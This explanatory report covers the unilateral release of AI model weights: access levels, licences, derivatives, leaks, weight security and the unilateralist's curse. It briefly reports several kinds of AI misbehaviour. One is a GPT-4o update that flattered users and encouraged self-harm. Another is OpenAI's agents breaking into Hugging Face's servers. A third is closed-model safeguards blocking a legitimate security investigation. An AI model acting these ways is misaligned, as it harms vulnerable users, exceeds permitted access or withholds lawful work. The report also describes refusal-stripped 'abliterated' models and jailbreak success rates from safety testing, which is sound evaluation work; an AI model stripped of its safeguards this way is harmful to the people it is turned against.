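# Unilateral Release of AI Model Weights by States, Companies and Individuals

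## What does releasing model weights involve?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models, while others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, publish weights for anyone to download. A release is unilateral when a single state, company or person decides to publish weights without the agreement of others affected by it. Such releases are now common in the industry, and they bring large benefits as well as risks. Nobody can take the weights back after a release, which makes it different from most other product decisions.

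### Weights and openness

A language model turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of calculation, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts their size at 810 gigabytes when each weight takes up 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review published by the UK government, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

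Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but these models usually do not meet the definition. In software, the term means that people can read the source code, change it and pass it on for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, applies a similar standard to AI, requiring developers to share the training code and enough detail about the training data for others to build a comparable system. Most developers who publish weights share neither. Meta supplies only the code for running its Llama models, and its licences also restrict what users may do with them. Weights are more like a finished program than its source code, because people can run and alter them without learning how they were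 made.

The parts missing from a release matter less for control than one might expect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are the component people need to repurpose a model. People do this mainly by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or a legal specialism, but it can also weaken the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

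How much a release matters depends on how close the model is to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. In some fields the gap has been small. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), though this was a single, narrow test.

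### The range of access

There are several options between secrecy and full publication. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains that a developer can open or restrict the weights, code, data and documentation separately, and that licences also vary. The table uses the scale and examples from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and adds gated download and a column on what the developer keeps.

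| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted application (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one app or website | Watch use, block users, change or withdraw the model |
| API, a connection for other people's programs (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Build the model into their own products | The same |
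| Fine-tuning through an API (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | The same, and screen the fine-tuning |
| Gated download | Run and alter the weights, if approved | Choose the recipients, then rely on their promises |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Run, alter and copy the weights | Offer new versions that users may ignore |
| Weights, data and code (BigScience's BLOOM) | Also study and repeat the training | The same |

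Developers lose the most control with a gated download, because this is when approved users outside the organization first get a copy of the weights. Any one of them can then make the model fully public by uploading the files elsewhere. Developers who want outside scrutiny without that risk can use structured access, which lets approved users work with a model under conditions while the weights stay private. They can also use staged release, which widens access in steps with a check before each one.

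### One release, step by step

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a large language model that it published in 2026, in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, describes the sequence. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access, including through an API, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI had all the powers of a host, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as monitoring use, limiting its rate, spotting anomalies, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating safeguards and shutting the model down.

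A developer begins by uploading the model files to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, usually with a description of the model and a licence. In doing so, it gives up the ability to choose who uses the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the developer's own, and an open release gives all of these groups access at once.

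A licence gives the developer only weak control over what these people do. Standard open-source licences grant broad rights without conditions on use, so some developers write their own terms, as Z.AI did for GLM-5.3. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of models have customized licences that restrict use. It is unclear whether a court would uphold such terms. They rest on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that weights may not qualify for it. The same paper expects private companies to comply anyway, for fear of a lawsuit. A criminal group or a foreign army has less to fear from one. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

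Then people download the files. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists GLM-5.3's weights as published on 4 September 2026, with about 410,000 downloads from Hugging Face. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy and no longer knows who runs it or for what.

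Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost 200,000 dollars or more before servers and electricity. Users can rent such machines, and smaller models need far less. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, runs on a personal computer with one graphics card, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Hardware therefore limits who can run the largest models, but it stops few organisations with a budget, and the developer does not control who can get it.

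Some people who download the weights keep them or upload them elsewhere, so the developer can no longer fully withdraw the release. It can delete its own page and ask the platform to remove copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removal by platforms puts a significant barrier in front of casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still use any copy that remains.

Others change the model. Compression makes it cheaper to run by shrinking it, sometimes with a loss of quality. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 reduces Llama 3.1 405B from 810 gigabytes to 405. Fine-tuning changes what the model does, and some people merge the weights of several models into one. A modified copy counts as a derivative model when someone other than the first developer publishes it. Under the working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a derivative must inherit another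 model's weights, not just its design.

Derivatives multiply quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces 146 derivatives back to a single IBM base model. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for its Qwen family, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Many derivatives are harmless or useful. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. The developer no longer has any say over how these models behave. Users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and publish the altered model for anyone to download.

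Finally, other companies run the model on their own servers and sell access to it, so their customers need no hardware of their own and no dealings with the original developer. These companies can monitor requests and block accounts, which restores much of the control lost when the weights were downloaded, but the developer has no part in it. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, each hosting company decides whether to switch, and private users may never hear of the correction.

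### Why the decision runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

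Wrongly withholding a model is therefore easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A developer that regrets withholding a model can still publish it, although the developer and the people who would have put the model to good use have lost time. After publishing, a developer can keep its next model private, and the released one will matter less as better models appear, but it cannot withdraw the copies that others already have.

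### What makes a release unilateral

A release is unilateral if one actor can carry it out alone, it affects people who had no part in the decision, and no one can reverse it. Launching a closed model on a website can meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the company can withdraw the service. A release that needed the consent of several governments would not meet the first.

Releasing model weights can help or harm outsiders. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the victims had no say in the original releases. Hugging Face, by contrast, benefited from other people's decisions to release weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked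 the work. The definition also covers thousands of small models that have little effect on anyone. It becomes important near the frontier, where a release can make a new capability available to everyone.

A leak also meets all three conditions. One employee or intruder can cause it, the public bears the consequences, and the copies are as hard to recall as if the developer had published them. Neither the public nor the developer has agreed to the release. Leaked weights may also be more dangerous than published ones, because closed models are more capable on average and a developer that never meant to publish has had no reason to prepare the model for hostile modification. Theft alone does not meet the definition, since a state that steals weights and keeps them to itself has not released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model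 weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why engineering cannot settle it

Engineers can try to make safeguards harder to strip and copies easier to trace. But even a perfect test of a model's dangers would leave open who has the authority to act on the result. Tse and colleagues expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, because they tolerate different amounts of risk. By the time a derivative causes harm, it may have passed between several parties in several countries, and no settled rule determines which of them is responsible. Many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can also together create a large risk for which no single publisher is to blame.

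Releasing model weights raises questions about who may decide, under what rules, and who bears the consequences. At present, the decision rests mostly with whoever holds the weights. A company can withhold a model it judges too dangerous to publish, but it has no say over a rival in another country that judges an equally capable model safe enough to release.

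## Who releases weights, and why?

Companies, states and individuals have different model weights to release and different reasons for releasing them. Companies train nearly all of the strongest models and usually publish weights for commercial reasons. States pay for some models and encourage companies to publish others. Individuals rarely have the money to train a large model, so they usually release weights that somebody else trained.

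### Why companies give models away

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then releases the weights can lose revenue, and how much depends on its position. The company with the best model can charge a premium, which it would lose if any hosting company could sell the same model. A company that is catching up has less to lose, because few customers would pay it a premium anyway. By publishing weights, it offers customers a model that they can alter, run on their own machines and keep, whatever the developer later decides.

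Events in 2026 made this offer more attractive. In early June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its strongest models. Dawn reported that the company took both offline because screening users was too complex. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights in this way. Dawn also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so the rising price of closed models probably mattered too. OpenRouter's customers also may not be typical.

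Companies also publish weights to attract developers. A programmer who has built software around one model has a reason to stay with its successors. Outsiders write tools for the model and get it working on hardware that the company never tested. The company can then sell hosted access to users who would rather not run the model themselves.

Other companies gain by making a rival's product cheap. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls this commoditizing a complement. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, so a company that sells ink gains when printers become cheaper. Stout's example is Linux, a free operating system. Android and much of cloud computing were built on it, and companies there made their money from other products. Nvidia, which sells the processors that AI models run on, is in a similar position. Its chief executive, Jensen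 Huang, backed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to impose broad restrictions on downloadable models. According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, the number of companies supporting the letter grew from 25 to 50 within a day. OpenAI and Google were among them, although they keep their best models closed, while Anthropic and Amazon had not signed.

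### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but claims that it consistently beat the other models tested. According to Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*, the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. This saves computation, but anyone running the model still has to store all of them. Digital Trends put the files at roughly 1.4 terabytes, which calls for a server with several processors.

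For eleven days, people could use K3 only through a hosted service. Moonshot said it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers to prepare the release. The delay also let it sell access before anyone else could download the model. Demand was so high that Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions, according to Global Times' *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. On 27 July it published the weights, a technical report and some of the software it had used to train and run the model.

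Most people can use Kimi K3's weights for free, but the licence sets conditions for large companies. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that a business selling access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million. Companies with very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3" to their users. These terms let small users spread the model for free while Moonshot can still charge the hosts most able to undercut its own service.

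The company has done well since. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August and that Moonshot had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion. It is unclear how much of this came from publishing the weights. Before anyone could download K3, it had already attracted more customers than Moonshot could serve, though the company had promised the weights from the start. Moonshot told Global Times that it publishes weights because open models give users more control over their data and because advanced AI will develop best in an open ecosystem. It may well believe this, but a company in its position would have had commercial reasons to publish anyway.

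Kimi K3 ranked fourth worldwide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that K3's cyber abilities were far behind those of frontier models in a British test, and noted a similar gap in mathematics. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how much danger its release adds in a particular field.

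On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale by training K3 on large numbers of Fable's answers. Stout reports that he also accused the company of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Moonshot had not publicly responded when the weights appeared, and China's Commerce Ministry said that US threats against Chinese AI companies had no factual basis. If the distillation accusation is true, Moonshot published abilities that Anthropic had developed and chosen to keep closed. A company can make part of a closed model's capability public in this way without obtaining its weights.

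Moonshot followed the same pattern with K3.1 Pro, which it first offered as a hosted service in October. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the company released the weights on 4 November. This time Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data. The finished model solved 81% of the problems in the company's own cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The reduction is modest, and no independent results confirm it.

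### Meta and Mistral

Meta has changed its policy twice. It built its reputation among developers on the open-weight Llama series, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away loses it few sales and puts pressure on rivals that sell access. But after reorganizing its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, it began keeping new models closed.

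Meta returned to open release on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Zuckerberg argued that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence. He also wanted American open models to take the lead from foreign ones, and The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026) quotes him calling for looser US restrictions on training data to make that possible.

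On 15 October Meta followed with a much larger release, a version of Muse Spark that CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* puts at 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model ever released by a US company and said it had given the model extra safety training because others could modify it. Zuckerberg argued for open AI both before and after Meta's retreat, so principle alone cannot explain the changes. Meta's competitive position probably explains more, since by August Chinese companies had taken Llama's former lead in open models.

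Mistral, a French company, has published weights more consistently. It offered Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, and anyone offering it to others as a service needs a commercial licence. Mistral had raised three billion euros in September, so investors evidently think a company can release weights and still be profitable.

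Mistral also acknowledged that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier. It adjusted the model's safeguards in response and reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. That figure applies to the model as published, before any fine-tuning.

### States

A government that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it suddenly, as non-Americans did when the Fable and Mythos models went offline. Some governments therefore want models that their own institutions can run. They may also want universities to study how such models work, or other countries to build on their technology. Publishing weights serves all of these purposes, though a state that only wanted a model for its own use could train one and keep it secret.

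Switzerland's Apertus is mainly a public research project, led by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, after training it on text in more than 1,000 languages. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes version 1.5, which also handles images and sound, and presents publicly built, fully documented models as the alternative to dependence on a few providers. The project publishes the weights, the training data, the code and the charter of principles that guides the models' behaviour. A public office can run Apertus without a vendor, and the models cover Romansh, a national language with few speakers.

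The scale is large for a public project. The project was allocated nine million GPU-hours for version 1.5, not counting idle time or the work of related projects. A GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour.

People who want to download the finished Apertus models from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. This step lets the Apertus team record who has agreed and send them updates, but it does little to restrict access. The team published the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone to pass them on, so later users may get copies without going through this step.

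The team put more effort into checks before publication. It removed the refusals from copies of each candidate model, because it expected some users to do the same, and tested whether these copies would help someone build weapons or produce child sexual abuse material. A serious enough finding could block the release. The safeguards in the published 8-billion-parameter model were weak. It complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in one test, but with 31.5% of requests written to get round its refusals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability. This is a reasonable basis for releasing Apertus, but it would not justify releasing a much stronger model from the same team.

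China's government relies on companies to release weights. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot introduced its K3 model, President Xi Jinping told the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the advance of AI (The Wire China, 2026). The next day, Beijing's city government publicized K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

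Xi gave his speech a day after K3 launched, so it cannot have prompted the release. But other developers can infer from official praise that publishing weights is politically safe, at least for now, though Beijing may still restrict the most capable models. China gains influence when foreign companies build on Chinese models. Stout considers this a serious long-term risk for the United States, because those companies might later adopt Chinese hardware and software too.

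Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, attributes China's open releases partly to US export controls. One plausible mechanism is that a company with too few advanced chips to serve users worldwide can publish its weights and let others supply the hardware. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips.

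### Individuals

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, the first model in Meta's Llama series. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, approving applicants case by case and barring commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a method of sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but a torrent has no central copy to delete, and the files kept circulating.

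Within days of the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, published software that could run the smaller versions of the model on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticize Meta's precautions. The leak did not persuade Meta to guard its weights more closely, and in July it published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for commercial use. Meta has not named the leaker, and the motive is unknown. A leaker who wants to share a model with friends or make a point about open science can cause the same release as one who wants to do harm.

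In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Developers of large models often rely on outside companies to test or host them, and each company that receives a copy increases the number of people who could leak it.

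Thieves have to break in or recruit someone who has access. By the end of 2025, there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights. This is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to use them secretly. An activist or a criminal seeking attention would be more likely to release them publicly.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It proposes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most attacks by the most capable states. As one defence, Anthropic began in 2025 to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Larger files then take longer to steal, which gives security staff more time to notice. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second,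 for example, an intruder would need about 39 hours to copy the 1.4 terabytes of a model like K3, but under four hours to copy the 132 gigabytes of Apertus's larger model. A rate limit does not prevent a release by a customer or host who already has the files.

People can make derivative models from openly released weights without stealing anything. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from a section of 4chan notorious for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run automated accounts that posted about 15,000 messages on the same board in a day. Other users did not know at first that they were arguing with a model.

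Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded them more than a thousand times. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning what he had done. Kilcher called the project a prank, and the documented harm was small. Still, he needed no permission from the people who made GPT-J, and he went through none of the reviews that a company or university might have required. Someone making a derivative today can start from a far more capable model, although altering one as large as K3 takes much more hardware.

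### The private incentive

States, companies and individuals have different motives for releasing weights, but they share an incentive problem because most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose an actor gains 1 from publishing a model, and the release does a total harm of 50, of which the actor bears 1%. The actor loses 0.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead, so it publishes, and the rest of the world loses 49.5. More generally, the actor publishes whenever *g* is greater than *s* × *H*, where *g* is its gain, *H* is the total harm and *s* is the share of the harm it bears. With these numbers, it would hold back only if it bore more than 2% of the harm. The same reasoning applies when the harm is uncertain, since a 5% chance of a harm of 1,000 is also an expected harm of 50.

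The actor in this example knows exactly how harmful the release would be and publishes anyway, so better testing would not change its decision. Mistral's release of Large 4 is similar in one respect, because the company published the weights while acknowledging that they might help attackers. This does not mean the release was harmful overall, because defenders can use the same model.

Such benefits to others are the main thing missing from the calculation. If the release brought outsiders a benefit of 60, the world as a whole would gain 11. The actor would publish with or without that benefit, because it compares only its own gain and loss. The same incentive can lead a company to withhold a model that would do far more good than harm, if publishing it would lose the company most of its sales.

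Actors bear different shares of the harm from a release. Suppose a release causes 50 units of harm, spread evenly over the world's population, and brings the publisher a gain of 1. China would bear about 17% of the harm, or 8.5, and would not publish. Switzerland would bear about 0.1%, or 0.05, and would still gain by publishing. Large states therefore have more reason to care about global harm than small states or companies, although a state that values influence abroad may gain much more than 1. An anonymous leaker bears almost none of the harm and may act for a very small gain.

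Governments can change the result by penalizing release. A 10% chance of a penalty worth 6 would reduce the actor's expected gain by 0.6, turning a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.1. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a similar threat in July 2026 when he raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. But his threat concerned the alleged theft of American technology, so it would not deter a company that had trained an equally dangerous model without such theft.

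### How many actors could publish near-frontier weights?

Six companies have recently published the weights of models that are arguably near the frontier. No official count exists, and the number depends on how close to the frontier a model has to be.

| Company | Open-weight model | Evidence of its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Yicai Global reported fourth place worldwide on a general index |
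| Z.AI | GLM-5.2 | Dawn reported scores almost level with top US models on several tests |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | The Straits Times reported performance rivalling top US systems |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | The Straits Times made the same assessment |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Meta claims the strongest US open-weight model to date |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral claims the best score of any Western open-weight model on a general index, behind Chinese open models |

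OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold stronger models that they could publish at any time, and OpenAI has already released the smaller gpt-oss models. These three bring the count to nine companies. Adding xAI and lesser-known developers gives a rough estimate of ten to fifteen. A stricter definition would give a much smaller number. K3's weak result in the British cyber test suggests that some companies in the table could not yet publish a model with frontier cyber capability.

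Apertus is well below this level, so a publicly funded supercomputer is not enough to put a state on the list. A government could still join the list by taking control of a company's model or stealing one. The people who could cause a release outnumber the companies, because they include employees with access to the weights and staff at any outside host or early customer that holds a copy. Developers do not publish how many people have this access.

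## Do independent decisions lead to too many releases?

The number of actors who can publish weights matters because a release needs only one of them. If fourteen companies judge a capability too dangerous to release and a fifteenth disagrees, the fifteenth can release it anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that groups in this position act too often, even when every member cares only about the common good. The paper calls this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

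*The Unilateralist's Curse* gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could undo the release. More recently, a team synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its work. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asks whether this was a case of the curse, since only one scientist in a hundred has to pursue such research for it to happen, even if the rest would leave it alone.

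### The model

Suppose that N actors could each take the same step, such as publishing a model with a certain capability. The step has a true value for the world, V*, which is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V*, so each actor estimates it with some error, *d*, and takes the step if the estimate, V* + *d*, is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, so no actor is biased towards publishing.

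Now suppose V* is negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. An actor does so unless its error is large enough to make the estimate positive, which means that *d* must be greater than −V*. Write F(−V*) for the probability that the error stays below that level. All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

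In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V* is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor then has a 0.84 probability of holding back and a 0.16 probability of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the probability that all hold back is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 0.5.

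| Actors able to release | Chance of release if V* = −1 | Chance of release if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

If the ten to fifteen companies near the frontier fitted the model exactly, a release with a value of −1 would happen between 82% and 93% of the time.

A more harmful release is less likely, because someone has to make a bigger mistake to publish it, but the chance depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors. If a release is twice as harmful and its effects are twice as hard to estimate, the chance that somebody publishes stays the same. The model therefore gives little reason to think a disaster is unlikely when experts understand it poorly.

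Extra actors help when a release would be good. If V* is +1, a single actor wrongly withholds the model 16% of the time, whereas five actors all withhold it only about once in 10,000 cases. Many independent publishers together miss very few good releases, but they also make more bad ones.

The same pattern occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for the right to mine a piece of land. The minerals are worth about the same to all of them, but each company makes its own estimate, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists studies that found the winner's curse in sales of mineral and book rights and in baseball's market for players.

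More bidders make the problem worse. The average of ten estimates is usually close to the truth, but if errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten is about 1.5 standard deviations too high. As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate while its highest estimate gets further from the truth, and when anyone can act alone, the member with the highest estimate decides for the group. Publishing differs from bidding in that an overoptimistic publisher imposes the loss on everyone, whereas an overoptimistic bidder mostly loses its own money.

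### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest following it by deliberating with the others, discounting one's own estimate, or deferring to a group or institution.

If five actors in the model deliberated by pooling their estimates and acting on the average, the chance of a wrong release at V* = −1 would fall from 58% to about 1%. In practice, the actors may not know of one another, and people who have shared all their evidence may still disagree. In some fields, sharing the evidence is itself dangerous. Scientists who accidentally made HIV transmissible through the air, for example, could not ask others whether to publish without revealing much of what they knew. AI developers can consult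 others more safely, because they can share test results or let outsiders examine an AI model through structured access while keeping the weights private.

Actors who cannot talk to one another can discount their own estimates of a release's value, as sensible bidders do when they offer less than they think a prize is worth. Before publishing, an actor would ask what the release is worth if its own estimate is the highest of all. Because the highest estimate is probably too high, the actor should publish only if its estimate exceeds some positive threshold.

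Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They assume that V* follows a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad proposals are equally common, and that the errors are standard normal and independent. They also assume that every actor knows this and uses the same threshold. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a wrong release at V* = −1 from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that all four hold back a good release at V* = +1 from less than 0.1% to 6%. No developer could calculate its own threshold this precisely, because it doesn't know how many others could publish or how common harmful releases are.

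Deference lets actors keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of five people could act, the chance of a wrong release would drop from 58% to the 16% of a single actor. Nobody would accept that rule, but a majority vote is more realistic and would reduce the chance to about 3%. Someone who can't organize a vote could imagine one, and release only if most of the others able to do so would probably approve. Rules that let any one member block a release lead to too few releases, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

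There is a precedent for deference in science. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But deferring to national law may only shift the problem from developers to countries. If each country decides for itself what its developers may publish, the country with the most favourable view of a release decides for all of them.

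### Would rational actors be cursed?

The formula describes actors who follow their own estimates without considering what other people's decisions imply. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational actors would not behave this way. It adapts an argument that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made about juries in 1998.

Imagine 15 people who could each publish the same scientific paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each gets a private signal about the paper, and each signal is right 75% of the time. One of them, Anna, gets a good signal. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, since otherwise the paper comes out anyway, so she should decide as if nobody else will. If the other 14 publish whenever they get a good signal, their silence means that they all got bad ones. Together, their 14 bad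 signals and her one good signal make the odds about 1.6 million to one that the paper is bad, so she should not publish it.

But if everyone reasons like Anna, nobody publishes, whatever signal they get. She then learns nothing from the others' silence, her own signal is the best evidence she has, and she should publish after all. People can escape this circle by sometimes acting at random. The essay finds an equilibrium in which each person with a good signal publishes with a probability of about 15%, and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

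A bad paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all 15 followed their signals. If the group grew without limit, the first figure would settle near 42%. This corrects the popular version of the curse, in which enough actors make a bad outcome inevitable.

Rational caution also keeps back a good paper 18% of the time, so the group gets about 30% of cases wrong overall. One person following a single signal would get 25% wrong. Fifteen perfectly rational people who cannot talk would therefore do better to let one of them decide, and better still to vote, since a majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Rational caution reduces the damage, but the actors still need to coordinate.

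Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners could manage the curse without communicating, but they doubt that real people reason so well. The evidence from auctions is mixed. The LessWrong essay cites a study of federal auctions in which companies bid very rationally, but *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers of construction companies, who bid for contracts in their jobs, fell for the winner's curse as often as students did. It also quotes a 1989 conclusion that the curse is probably strongest in new markets where participants come and go, because they have little chance to learn. The market for frontier models is young, and companies enter it often.

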